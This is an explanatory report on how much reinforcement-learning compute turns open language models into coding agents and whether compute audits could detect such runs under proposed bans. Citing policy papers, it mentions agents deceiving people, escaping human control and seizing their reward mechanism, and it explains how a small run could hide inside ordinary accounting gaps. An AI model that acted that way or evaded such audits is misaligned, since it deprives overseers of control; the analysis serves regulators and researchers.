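# How little compute reinforcement learning needs to make a model a better agent, and whether a compute audit would notice

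## What is being judged: an agentic run, a meaningful gain and a compute audit

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by letting it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts and adjusting the model to make the behaviour behind the high scores more likely. Developers now use it to turn language models, which produce text, into agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by issuing commands to other software. Several groups have reported large gains from small reinforcement learning runs that started from models anyone can download. Some policy researchers want governments to permit AI tools but forbid the training of general autonomous agents. To enforce such a ban, governments would need a way to detect forbidden runs. One candidate is a compute audit, which compares the computation a developer declares with the computation its chips performed.

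Suppose a developer declares that it used one million GPU-hours in a quarter (a GPU-hour is one AI chip occupied for one hour), and an inspector who checks the chip inventory and job logs counts 1.03 million. The figures are illustrative, but this kind of gap is ordinary. Jobs crash and restart, chips sit reserved but idle, and two engineers can count the same job differently, so the 3% difference may be an honest error. But it is also 30,000 GPU-hours, and someone could have used part of them to train an agent. Whether the inspector should worry depends on the least compute that produces a meaningful gain in agent ability, and on how large a discrepancy the inspector must attribute to honest inaccuracy.

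Two publications already propose versions of this arrangement. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) wants developers to report the total floating-point operations (FLOP, the usual unit for the computation in a training run) used to produce their large models, at first as good-faith quarterly estimates and eventually as figures with cryptographic proof. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, is more intrusive. It would require developers to hand over the training code, training data and a FLOP estimate before any run above a monitoring threshold. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would then have to approve the run in writing. The draft's definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning.

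### From language model to agent

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. It writes by predicting one token after another. To affect anything beyond its own text, it needs a scaffold, which is a program that connects it to other software. The scaffold lists the available tools in the model's input, watches the output for commands, runs them and adds the results to the input. The model then continues from there.

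Suppose the task is to fix a bug in a codebase. The model writes a command to list the files, and the scaffold returns the list. The model then opens a file, changes a line, runs the tests, gets an error message, and changes something else, continuing until it submits its work or reaches a step limit. One complete attempt is called an episode or a rollout.

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than five hundred works, formally describes how agentic reinforcement learning differs from older reinforcement learning for language models. In the older setting, an episode is a single step in which the model receives one prompt, gives one response and gets one score. In the agentic setting, the model acts repeatedly in an environment that it sees only in part and that changes as it acts. Some of its output is plain text, which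 doesn't affect the environment, and some is action, which either fetches information or changes something. The reward can come at the end, for instance when the code passes its tests, or in parts along the way.

A scaffold alone will turn a capable model into an agent of sorts, without further training. From here on, an agentic run means a reinforcement-learning run that trains a model to complete multi-step tasks by acting in an environment. The base model is the model before that run, and it may already have had a great deal of training.

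### The training loop

The loop starts with a batch of tasks, each with an automatic check, such as a set of tests or a known answer. The current model attempts every task several times, and the attempts differ because it picks its tokens with some randomness. A checking program gives each finished episode a reward, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training program then changes the weights slightly to make the tokens the model wrote in the better episodes more probable and those in the worse ones less probable. The updated model attempts another batch, and the loop repeats. Nobody has to write out a correct solution, whereas supervised fine-tuning, the main alternative, trains a model to imitate example answers or recorded episodes.

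"Better" needs a yardstick. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network to estimate how well an attempt ought to go, and that network costs memory and computation of its own. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It drops the second network and compares each episode with the other episodes on the same task. The resulting score is the episode's advantage:

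advantage = (the episode's reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Say the model tries to fix the bug eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25. The two successes are 0.75 above the mean and the six failures are 0.25 below it, so the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or +1.73, and each failure has −0.58. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. The wrong turns in a successful episode get as much credit as the step that fixed the bug, and the credit for useless steps averages out only over many episodes.

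The weight update then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one, but the objective stops rewarding changes to a token's probability beyond a set limit in each update. Many versions also penalize the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools on mathematical problems, omits this penalty and applies the same advantage formula to whole tool-using attempts. Moving from single answers to agents therefore leaves the advantage calculation unchanged, but it makes episodes longer and requires something to run the tools.

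The advantages for other groups of eight follow from the same formula:

| Successes in eight episodes | Standard deviation | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | – |

The top and bottom rows matter most for how much compute a run needs. If all eight episodes fail, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so programmers add a very small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), on training with automatically checkable rewards, mentions this constant in its account of GRPO. All eight advantages are then zero, and the run has used the compute for eight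 full episodes without producing anything to learn from. The same happens if all eight succeed. A lone success among failures, by contrast, gets the largest positive advantage in the table.

*Navigate the Unknown* (2025) describes how, on hard problems, most attempts score 0 and a group of attempts offers little guidance. If a model solves a task once in a hundred attempts, 92% of its groups of eight will contain no success. At one in twenty the figure is 66%, and at one in four it is 10%. A small run is therefore realistic only if the base model already succeeds occasionally, or if the developer can find tasks on which it does. Much of a method's apparent efficiency may come from the quality of the base model.

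### Proposals to allow tools and forbid agents

A tool-only rule permits narrow or non-autonomous AI systems and forbids training general autonomous agents. No government enforces such a rule, and proposals differ on which systems they would forbid.

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) proposes barring developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and putting stringent controls on the resources needed to build them. It argues that such agents have an incentive to deceive people and thwart human control, and that tests are unlikely to reveal this. A summary from CHAI, the lead author's research centre at Berkeley, also titled *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), explains that testers may have to give a system the chance to escape human control to find out whether it would. If that is right, a regulator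 has to act on the training instead of waiting to examine the finished agent.

Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, draws a narrower line, around systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He thinks the danger lies in the combination, and he calls systems that lack it and stay under human control "Tool AI". A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, so it would be permitted, as would a capable general system that is passive. For systems with all three properties he wants strict liability, in some cases with personal criminal liability, in the hope that companies will choose not to build them. Hard caps on computation would back up the liability. Under a scheme like this, training a model to act would not be an offence in itself, because it would also matter how general and capable the result was.

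*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a research programme rather than a statute. Its aim is to build a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions with stated uncertainty, but pursues no goals in the world. The paper identifies reinforcement learning as one source of risk. A reward is an imperfect statement of what people want, and a system that maximizes it hard may exploit the imperfection or, in the extreme case, seize control of the reward mechanism. The paper also lists ways to make an agent less dangerous: narrowing its knowledge, restricting its actions, or shortening the horizon over which it can plan.

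Objections to a tool-only rule are older than today's language models. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a disagreement about whether AI tools would stay tools. Eric Drexler held that a set of them could automate AI development to a superhuman level without any goal-driven agent. Nick Bostrom and the essayist Gwern Branwen worried that the incentive to give a tool more general abilities would prove too strong, since a system can help people more when they hand more work over to it. Aguirre concedes something similar in a footnote, where he says it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn autonomous. A tool-only rule would be easier to enforce if that conversion took a vast training run, because enforcers could focus on runs of that size. If a few thousand GPU-hours are enough, every permitted general model could be turned into a forbidden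 one with little compute.

Legislators have so far targeted superintelligence instead. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti reports that Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the British parliament on 8 September 2026 to prohibit superintelligence, and that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar have announced American legislation to do the same. Miotti, whose non-profit ControlAI has circulated its own draft bill in Congress, wants other AI development to continue. A ban on superintelligence is looser than a tool-only rule because it need not forbid modest agents, but both rules require telling one sort of training from another.

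### The size of a run and the kind of run

A regulator can limit the size of a training run or what the run may train a model to do. Most of the proposals do both. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues mainly limits size. They would rather restrict what a trained system can do, but they say nobody can confidently predict that before training it, while computation is relatively easy to define and measure. Above the draft's monitoring threshold, inspectors must also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Below the threshold, developers may train without oversight, so a sufficiently small agentic run would be lawful. A tool-only rule with no lower size limit would forbid the same run.

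Aguirre acknowledges that computation is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and calls a limit on it a "somewhat blunt tool". Others look at autonomy directly. *Position* (2025) proposes that governments regulate agents on the basis of "autonomous action sequences". *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) distinguishes levels of agency and objects to the last, full autonomy, arguing that people should always keep some control. Both approaches fit the worry about autonomous agents better than a FLOP count does, but they are much harder to apply to a rack of chips, since a run of a given size uses the same hardware whether it is teaching a model to act or to translate.

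For the inspector in the opening example, the significance of a 3% error depends on the rule. If the rule limits total compute, the error matters only when a developer is close to the limit. Under a rule that forbids a certain kind of run, a forbidden run of any size is a violation, and the total is only evidence of whether one took place. The accounts would still appear accurate if the run was small enough to fit within the 3% error.

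Taken literally, though, a rule based on the kind of training would also cover a student who spends a weekend teaching a small model to use a calculator, and no inspectorate would want to investigate that. We therefore need to define how much improvement makes a run worth finding before we can ask how small a dangerous run can be.

### What counts as a meaningful gain

Developers usually report an agent's ability as pass@1, the share of a benchmark's tasks that it solves in one attempt. Pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. Either reported figure can rise for reasons that would not interest a regulator, so this report counts a gain as meaningful only if it meets three conditions.

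A meaningful gain has to be larger than the spread between repeated runs. Agents choose their tokens partly at random, and on a benchmark of 500 tasks with one attempt at each, that alone can give a score near 57% a standard deviation of up to 2.2 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of up to 3.1 points. A rise from 57% to 62% is then only about 1.6 standard deviations, which is suggestive but not conclusive. A rise from 5% to 25% on the same benchmark is more than nine standard deviations. Repeating the training with a different random seed can add further variation, which re-testing a single trained model will not show.

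The gain also has to appear on held-out tasks, which the model did not see in training, and in a second scaffold with different tools and a different command format. A model can score badly at first because it gets the format of the scaffold's commands wrong, and a short training run may do little more than correct that. The score then rises sharply, but rewriting the instructions could have had much the same effect. A gain that also appears in the second scaffold is more likely to reflect a change in how the model works through a task.

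Finally, the gain has to be enough to change which multi-step tasks the model completes. This is the least exact of the conditions, and pass@k helps to apply it. Two models can both score 5% at pass@1 but differ in how much GRPO can learn from their attempts. If one has a 5% chance on every task, eight attempts raise its share of solved tasks to 34%, and GRPO has plenty to learn from in the mix of successes and failures. If the other always solves the same 5% of tasks and never any of the rest, eight attempts leave it at 5%. Every group of eight then has equal rewards, and the run cannot begin without easier tasks, partial rewards or some examples to imitate. A run that takes the first model to 25% at pass@1 may only make it more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. That still counts as a meaningful gain, because someone who leaves an agent unattended on a job with no automatic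 check at the end gets only one attempt.

This is why a rise from 5% to 25% would mean something different to a regulator than a rise from 57% to 62%, even if both were beyond statistical doubt. The first cuts the average number of attempts a user needs for each success from twenty to four, which for some purposes would make an unusable system usable. The second cuts it from about 1.75 to 1.6. Under a tool-only rule, the model at 57% would already have been the problem before the run began, and the regulator would ask how it had reached that level.

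The comparison has limits. A model that scores 25% is still a poor agent, and if a job consists of three such tasks in a row, it will finish fewer than one in sixty jobs. Failures caused only by formatting are also most common when the starting score is low, so the largest gains most need to be checked on the second scaffold. And a five-point gain at the upper end could matter a good deal if it came entirely from the longest tasks on the benchmark, which no earlier version of the model had finished.

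## Counting the compute of a reinforcement-learning run

There are two common ways to estimate how much compute a training run used. A hardware count is based on how many chips ran, for how long and how fast. A token count is based on the model's size and how many tokens it processed. For ordinary pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, the two agree fairly well. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training, calculates that DeepSeek's V3 model took about 2.66 million GPU-hours. Its token count, based on 14.8 trillion tokens, is about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A hardware count for the same hours, with the chips at 30% of their peak speed, gives 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For an agentic run, the two methods can differ by a factor of ten or more, so a FLOP figure is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

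### Counting from chips and hours

The hardware count is a multiplication:

hardware count = chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilization

The peak is the fastest rate the chip can reach at a given numerical precision. Nvidia's H100, which several of the runs below used, peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers. Utilization is the share of the peak that the job achieves. Developers usually record their chips and hours, but outsiders nearly always have to guess the utilization.

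Epoch AI used this method in 2025 for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a reasoning model from Nvidia. Nvidia had reported 140,000 H100-hours for the reinforcement-learning stage. Epoch rounded the H100's peak to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, assumed 30% utilization and got about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. It noted that large training runs tend to reach 30–40% utilization, but that reinforcement learning might be different. Epoch also had to pick a precision, because Nvidia generated the model's attempts with 8-bit numbers and updated the weights with 16-bit ones. It used the 16-bit peak, and the 8-bit peak would have doubled the estimate.

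### Counting from parameters and tokens

The token count needs no information about the chips:

token count = active parameters × (2 × tokens generated or read + 6 × tokens trained on)

To process one token, a chip multiplies each of the model's weights, or parameters, by a number and adds the result to a running sum, so this forward pass takes two operations per parameter. Training also requires a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change and takes about four operations per parameter, bringing the total to about six. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, only those active weights count. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but activates 37 billion per token.

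In an agentic run, a token typically goes through the model once during the episode and once in training, which takes a total of eight FLOP per parameter. Some algorithms need extra passes. The version of GRPO in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) keeps the penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, so that copy must also process every token, which adds two FLOP per parameter.

Agents also read a lot of text they didn't write, such as file contents and error messages. The training program excludes this text from the objective, but the chips still process it. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, accounts for this text. Cognition multiplies the number of tokens the model writes by 1 + r, where r is the number of new input tokens per output token. Together AI, a cloud company, generated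 a large set of coding episodes called CoderForge. Its r must be above 1, because the model wrote 2.91 billion tokens and the episodes kept for training contain 6.70 billion.

The compute count also depends on caching, because the model's input at each turn is the whole history of the episode so far. Unless the software caches its intermediate results, it has to reprocess that whole history at every turn instead of only the new part. Cognition keeps each episode on the same chips so that the cache survives. Together AI's cache covered about 90% of the 452 billion input tokens in CoderForge, and the remaining 10% was still some fifteen times the number of output tokens.

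Epoch estimated the reinforcement-learning compute of Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, by counting tokens. The reinforcement-learning stage had 90 steps, with 64 problems per step and 8 attempts per problem. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, a figure Epoch read by eye from a graph, that comes to 460 million tokens. Training on them at six FLOP per parameter per token takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Generating them takes another two FLOP per parameter per token, which raises the total to about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

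### DeepSWE: the run and its result

DeepSWE is a coding agent that Together AI and Agentica, a group at Berkeley, released in July 2025. It is a good test of both methods because its developers published so much about it. They started from Qwen3-32B, an openly released language model, and trained it for six days on 64 H100s, according to Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025). They used 4,500 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection of real codebases with problems to fix and tests to check the fixes. Agentica's *DeepSWE-Preview*, the model's information page, confirms that they used only reinforcement learning, with no supervised fine-tuning beforehand.

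The agent could run shell commands, search the code, edit files and submit its work. An episode received a reward of 1 if the submitted change passed a selection of the project's tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. Each training step ran eight episodes on each of 64 tasks, so 512 episodes ran at once, each in its own container (an isolated copy of the codebase and the software it needs). The algorithm was a modified GRPO that dropped the division by the standard deviation and the penalty for drifting. It also excluded from the weight updates any episode that hit the limit on context, time or number of steps. In some of those episodes, the agent had produced a correct fix by chance without identifying it as correct, and Together AI found that rewarding them could make training collapse.

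After 200 steps, pass@1 had risen from 23% to 42% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. The final score is an average over 16 runs, and the developers had removed training tasks that came from codebases in the benchmark. By the standard set out earlier, the 19-point rise is far outside sampling noise.

The gain also persists in a different scaffold, though it is smaller. *SkyRL-Agent* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSWE in a simpler scaffold with only a shell and a file editor. DeepSWE scored 36.4% and the untrained Qwen3-32B scored 24.4%. The 12-point difference is about four standard deviations for single attempts at 500 tasks. The shorter context limit in this test and DeepSWE's training with the original tools may each account for part of its drop from 42%.

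Together AI's headline figure of 59% is the agent's score when it attempts each task 16 times and a selector picks one attempt to submit. The selector uses two other models, one trained separately to judge the proposed fixes and one that writes new tests for them. A selector that always chose correctly would score 71%, the agent's pass@16. Comparing 59% with the base model's 23% would attribute to the training run gains that came partly from the 15 additional attempts and the two other models.

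### DeepSWE counted both ways

Six days on 64 chips is 9,216 GPU-hours, 0.4% more than the 9,180 that Cao and colleagues list. The parameter count below comes from SpeedyLabsAI's *SA-SWE-32B*, the information page for another model trained from Qwen3-32B.

| Quantity | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chip time | 64 × 6 × 24 = 9,216 GPU-hours | from reported figures |
| Peak rate of an H100, 16-bit | 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | specification |
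| FLOP if the chips ran at peak | 3.3 × 10²² | calculated |
| Utilization | 30% | assumed |
| **Hardware count** | **1.0 × 10²²** | calculated |
| Episodes | 200 × 512 = 102,400 | from reported figures |
| Tokens per episode, written and read | 30,000 | assumed |
| Parameters | 32.8 billion | reported |
| FLOP per parameter per token | 2 + 6 = 8 | assumed |
| **Token count** | **8 × 10²⁰** | calculated |

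The hardware count is about twelve times the token count, and changing the assumed episode length doesn't close the gap. The sources conflict on how long episodes could get. rLLM's *DeepSWE Software Engineering Agent Example*, the documentation for the training software, gives a context of 16K tokens in a comment next to the training command, but another page about rLLM lists a maximum of 65,536. Together AI's CoderForge episodes on R2E-Gym tasks averaged about 42,000 tokens, though with a different model. The token count falls to 4 × 10²⁰ at 16,000 tokens an episode and is 1.1 × 10²¹ at 42,000. If every episode had filled a 65,536-token context, it would be 1.8 × 10²¹, still less than a fifth of the hardware count.

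### Why the counts disagree

The two counts would match if the chips had averaged about 2.5% of their peak rather than 30%. Such a low figure is plausible because a reinforcement-learning run spends most of its time generating episodes, which these chips do inefficiently. Generation takes over 70% of the time in agentic training, according to *ROSE* (2026). Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues explain in *TIDE* (2026) that training is usually limited by how fast a chip can calculate, whereas generation is limited by how fast the chip can read its memory, because it has to load all the model's weights to produce each token. When a chip generates many episodes at once, each load of the weights produces a token for every episode.

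DeepSWE ran 512 episodes on 64 H100s, or eight per chip. At 16 bits per weight, Qwen3-32B takes up 65.6 gigabytes. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second, so it can read all the weights about 51 times a second, and each read produces one token for every episode in progress. With eight episodes, that gives about 400 tokens a second, or 2.7% of the chip's peak arithmetic rate. In practice several chips would share one copy of the model, but the ratio stays the same. Processing tool output uses more of the peak rate, because the chip can handle many of those tokens at once. For the text the model writes, 2.7% is roughly the most this arrangement could reach, even if the chips never waited.

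The chips were certainly idle some of the time. *JigsawRL* (2026) reports that in agentic runs the chips work intensely while the model reads new input, more slowly while it writes, and not at all while a tool runs on ordinary processors. Episodes also finish at different times, so towards the end of a step a few long ones hold up the next update while most of the chips are idle. DeepSWE let an episode run for up to 20 minutes. Jacob and colleagues measured the loss from idle chips and shrinking batches at 17–40% of GPU-hours, but their tasks were mathematics problems and database queries, where the tools are quick.

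Coding environments are slower because the software has to start a container for each episode and run the project's tests at the end. Cao and colleagues found that GPUs sat idle during both steps, and that overlapping them with generation for other episodes made their run 1.55 times as fast. *Part II* (2025), which covers a training system called ROLL Flash, reports a smaller saving from a similar change, which cut a coding run from 10.22 hours to 8.32. *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026) compared two training systems and found that GPUs were busy 45% of the time with veRL, a widely used package that DeepSWE's training software builds on, and 93% of the time with the other.

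These percentages show how much of the time a GPU was doing something, not how much of its peak arithmetic rate it used, which is what utilization means in the hardware count. A GPU generating text for eight episodes looks fully busy while running at under 3% of its peak. An auditor who put a 90% reading from a monitoring screen into the formula would overestimate the arithmetic many times over.

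The same assumptions give a rough breakdown of DeepSWE's 9,216 GPU-hours. Updating the weights at 30% utilization would take about 570 GPU-hours. Generating all three billion tokens at 400 a second would take about 2,100, or less if the model read many of them instead of writing them. The remaining 6,500 or so would have gone to waiting, starting containers, copying new weights to the generating chips and handling long contexts. These figures are estimates, but they fit the behaviour that the other groups recorded.

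Counting tokens also underestimates the compute because it leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to all the earlier ones, which takes more compute as the episode gets longer. For a model of Qwen3-32B's dimensions and a 30,000-token episode, attention adds roughly half as much again, bringing the total to about 1.2 × 10²¹. Rereading would add more if the software cached nothing, because the model would have to process the whole episode so far at every turn. In the similar run by Cao and colleagues, episodes averaged 18 turns at the start and 25 later. If DeepSWE's episodes had 25 turns of equal length, then without caching the model would have read 390,000 tokens per episode instead of 30,000, for a total of 3.2 × 10²¹ before attention. *RollArt* (2025) found that reading rather than writing takes most of the time in environments with many turns, and in *ROSE*'s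 tests on eight GPUs, caching made generation up to 3.4 times as fast.

So DeepSWE's training run probably performed between 10²¹ and a few times 10²¹ FLOP, and the 10²² figure is best read as the capacity of the chips it tied up. The GPU-hours are much more certain than either figure. This matters because the proposals by Aguirre and by Scher and colleagues both ask developers to declare FLOP. Unless the rule specifies a counting method, a developer who counts tokens and an inspector who counts chips could disagree in good faith about this run by a factor of twelve.

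### DeepSWE next to other runs

Epoch also estimated about 6 × 10²³ FLOP and two trillion generated tokens for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. The two numbers are consistent, since two trillion tokens, at eight FLOP per token for each of the 37 billion active parameters, require 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch acknowledged many uncertainties, and the estimate now seems several times too high, judging by DeepSeek's own figures.

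*DeepSeek-R1* reports 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, a version trained only with reinforcement learning, and 41,000 for R1 itself. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same 16-bit peak. Even running at that peak throughout, they would have performed 5.1 × 10²³ FLOP, less than the estimate. At 30% of peak, they would have performed 1.5 × 10²³. The token count also suggests that the estimate is too high. R1-Zero's training had 10,400 steps of 512 answers, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 after that. Even if every answer had reached the limit, the total would be 0.21 trillion tokens, about a tenth of Epoch's figure for R1.

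More recent disclosures of agentic training tend to give hours rather than FLOP. *Glasseek* (2026), which trained a search agent from a 9-billion-parameter model, reports about 1,536 GPU-hours for 100 steps of reinforcement learning. For an agent that writes research reports, *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives 750 hours on A100s, an older Nvidia chip with about a third of the H100's peak 16-bit speed. The table assumes 30% utilization throughout.

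| Run | GPU-hours | Hardware count (FLOP) | Token count (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | – | – | 4–5 × 10¹⁹ |
| *DEEPRUBRIC* | 750 | 2.5 × 10²⁰ | – |
| *Glasseek* | 1,536 | 1.6 × 10²¹ if on H100s | – |
| DeepSWE | 9,216 | 1.0 × 10²² | 8 × 10²⁰ |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 101,000 | 1.1 × 10²³ | at most 8 × 10²² |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 | 1.5 × 10²³ | – |

Runs can only be compared within a column. DeepSWE took about sixteen times as much computation as Phi-4-reasoning by token count, and about a fifteenth as much as Llama-Nemotron Ultra by hardware count. Comparing DeepSWE's hardware count with Phi-4-reasoning's token count would make DeepSWE's run look more than two hundred times larger. Phi-4-reasoning, Llama-Nemotron Ultra and the DeepSeek models are reasoning models that learned mostly from single answers, so their runs show the scale of reinforcement learning in early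 2025 but not how much compute it takes to train an agent.

GPU-hours are also an imperfect measure because they depend on the speed of the environment. *Glasseek* used about seven GPU-minutes per episode and DeepSWE about five and a half, although *Glasseek*'s model is less than a third the size of DeepSWE's. Different chips and longer episodes may explain some of this, but slow tools could also contribute. *DEEPRUBRIC* notes that its GPU-hours depend on the type of chip and how quickly its search system responds, so it also reports the numbers of weight updates and episodes.

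Commercial runs are already much larger than runs like DeepSWE, even at companies that specialize in coding agents. Baronio and colleagues say that Cognition trained its SWE-1.6 coding model on thousands of GB200s, which are newer Nvidia chips, and that its infrastructure now provides a hundred times as much compute as it had for the previous version. They don't give the run's total compute in hours or FLOP.

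### What the published figures leave out

All of these totals cover only the chips that trained the model in the final run. They leave out the work that other machines did and the work that the developers did before that run.

The environments usually run on ordinary processors. DeepSWE's containers ran on a cluster that could grow beyond 1,000 processor cores, with over six terabytes of fast storage on each machine. NVIDIA's *SWE RL Case Study* (2026) estimates about one core per coding task, so 512 simultaneous episodes need about 512 cores. It also reports that a training step takes around 20 minutes for coding and about seven for its other environments. Counting the processors wouldn't change a FLOP total much, because a thousand cores do less arithmetic than a single H100 at its peak, but a run of this kind can't do without them.

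Some agents depend on other models during training, and those models can be larger than the agent. Cao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent that needed a second model to summarize web pages. When they ran a 32-billion-parameter summarizer on a GPU of their own, each training iteration took 2,102 seconds. They then paid an outside service to run the summarizer, which cut the time to 592 seconds. This also moved the summarizer's computation to another company's data centre, so a count of the training chips would not include it.

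Many developers fine-tune a model on examples written by a stronger model before reinforcement learning, and generating those examples can cost more than the run itself. Epoch notes that Microsoft fine-tuned Phi-4-reasoning on data from OpenAI's o3-mini, and Nvidia fine-tuned Llama-Nemotron Ultra on data from DeepSeek-R1. Epoch's totals for the two models don't include producing that data. Together AI puts the cost of generating the CoderForge episodes at $130,000, while the whole DeepSWE run comes to about $18,000 at Epoch's price of $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSWE's own training used no data from a stronger model, but it started from a model that others had already trained extensively.

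Evaluation uses less compute than training. Sixteen runs through a 500-task benchmark make 8,000 episodes, about 8% of the number DeepSWE trained on, and evaluation doesn't update any weights. The model that helps select the best of 16 attempts also had to be trained.

The compute used in failed and exploratory runs is the hardest to estimate. Together AI reports running thousands of containers at once for parallel experiments, compared with 512 for the final run, and describes several variants that didn't work. DeepSeek first tried its method on a 30-billion-parameter model with A100s, but its cost table covers only the later H800 hours. Epoch says that even fairly open developers publish nothing about research costs, and that these may far exceed the cost of the main run.

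How much that matters depends on who is doing the training. Whoever invents a method spends compute on failed attempts, but anyone who repeats the DeepSWE run can skip most of the search, because Agentica and Together AI have released its data, code and logs. People repeating a run may still have trouble getting it to work. SpeedyLabsAI's developers are independently trying to reproduce the recipe of Cao and colleagues, and they keep a public journal of every failure and fix. They say the checkpoints they have released come from early in training and behave much like the original Qwen3-32B.

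## The record of small runs: coding agents

Small reinforcement-learning runs are best documented for coding agents. A software project's own tests supply an automatic reward, and most groups report scores on the same benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. In the best-known result, 9,216 GPU-hours of training raised DeepSWE's score from 23% to 42%. Five other groups have trained coding agents from openly released models, and reinforcement learning raised the models' scores on that benchmark by 3 to 18.5 points.

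### A 72-billion-parameter agent: 11% to 39%

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an openly released model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It solved 11.4% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per task. The main problem was that it didn't follow the instructions for formatting commands. The scaffold requires one correctly marked command per turn, but the model would leave out the marker or send several commands at once.

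The group first used rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate its own successful episodes. The model attempted 7,249 tasks ten times each. The group kept 6,548 episodes that ended in a passing fix and trained the model on them, skipping any turn that had caused a formatting error. This raised the score to 20.5%.

The reinforcement learning used a variant of GRPO that penalizes long episodes and discards any group of episodes that all earn the same reward. The first stage allowed 40 turns per episode and raised the model's score to 35.7%. The second allowed 80 turns and twice the context, and raised the score to 39.0%.

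Rejection fine-tuning contributed 9.1 points of the 27.6-point gain (about a third), and reinforcement learning contributed 18.5. The second stage of reinforcement learning accounts for only 3.3 points, and part of that may come from the evaluation, in which the developers also gave the final model twice as much context. They also tested on newer problems from May and June, which were not in the training set. The first stage raised scores from 22.5% to 36.5% on the May problems and from 21.0% to 31.2% on the June problems, while the second made no difference beyond measurement error.

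After rejection fine-tuning, the model could solve 43.0% of the benchmark in at least one of ten attempts (pass@10). Much of the later rise in single-attempt success, to 39.0%, may therefore have come from the model becoming reliable at tasks it could already solve occasionally. But pass@10 also rose, to 58.4%, so the model also learned to solve some tasks it couldn't before.

Golubev and colleagues used 128 H200s (H100s with more memory) but don't say for how long. In three days, that many chips would use as many GPU-hours as DeepSWE did. The run had more than 100 iterations of 1,000 to 3,000 episodes each, so it generated at least 100,000 episodes. That is about as many as DeepSWE generated, and the model was more than twice the size of DeepSWE's.

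### SA-SWE-32B: a similar result for less

Like DeepSWE, Cao and colleagues' agent, SA-SWE-32B, started from Qwen3-32B with no fine-tuning beforehand. Its score rose from 24.4% to 39.4%. DeepSWE scored higher than 39.4% in its own scaffold but lower in Cao and colleagues' scaffold.

They claim training it took less than half as much compute as earlier models with similar scores. If the comparison is with DeepSWE, their run took less than about 4,600 GPU-hours. The better scheduling described earlier, which made training 1.55 times as fast, would explain most of the saving. They also gave the agent a code-search tool that made successful attempts more common, so more episodes were useful for training.

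An earlier, smaller agent from the same project did much worse. Golubev and colleagues list SkyRL-Agent-14B, trained from Qwen3-14B, at 18.0% before training and 21.6% after. With one attempt at each of 500 tasks, that difference is only about 1.4 standard deviations.

### SWE-Master: reinforcement learning after imitation

*SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger total gain, but very little of it came from reinforcement learning. The base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, scored 6.2%. Fine-tuning on about 60,000 examples from successful episodes by two stronger open models, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, raised the score to 57.8%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 61.4%. Imitation therefore accounts for 51.6 of the 55.2 points gained, or 93%.

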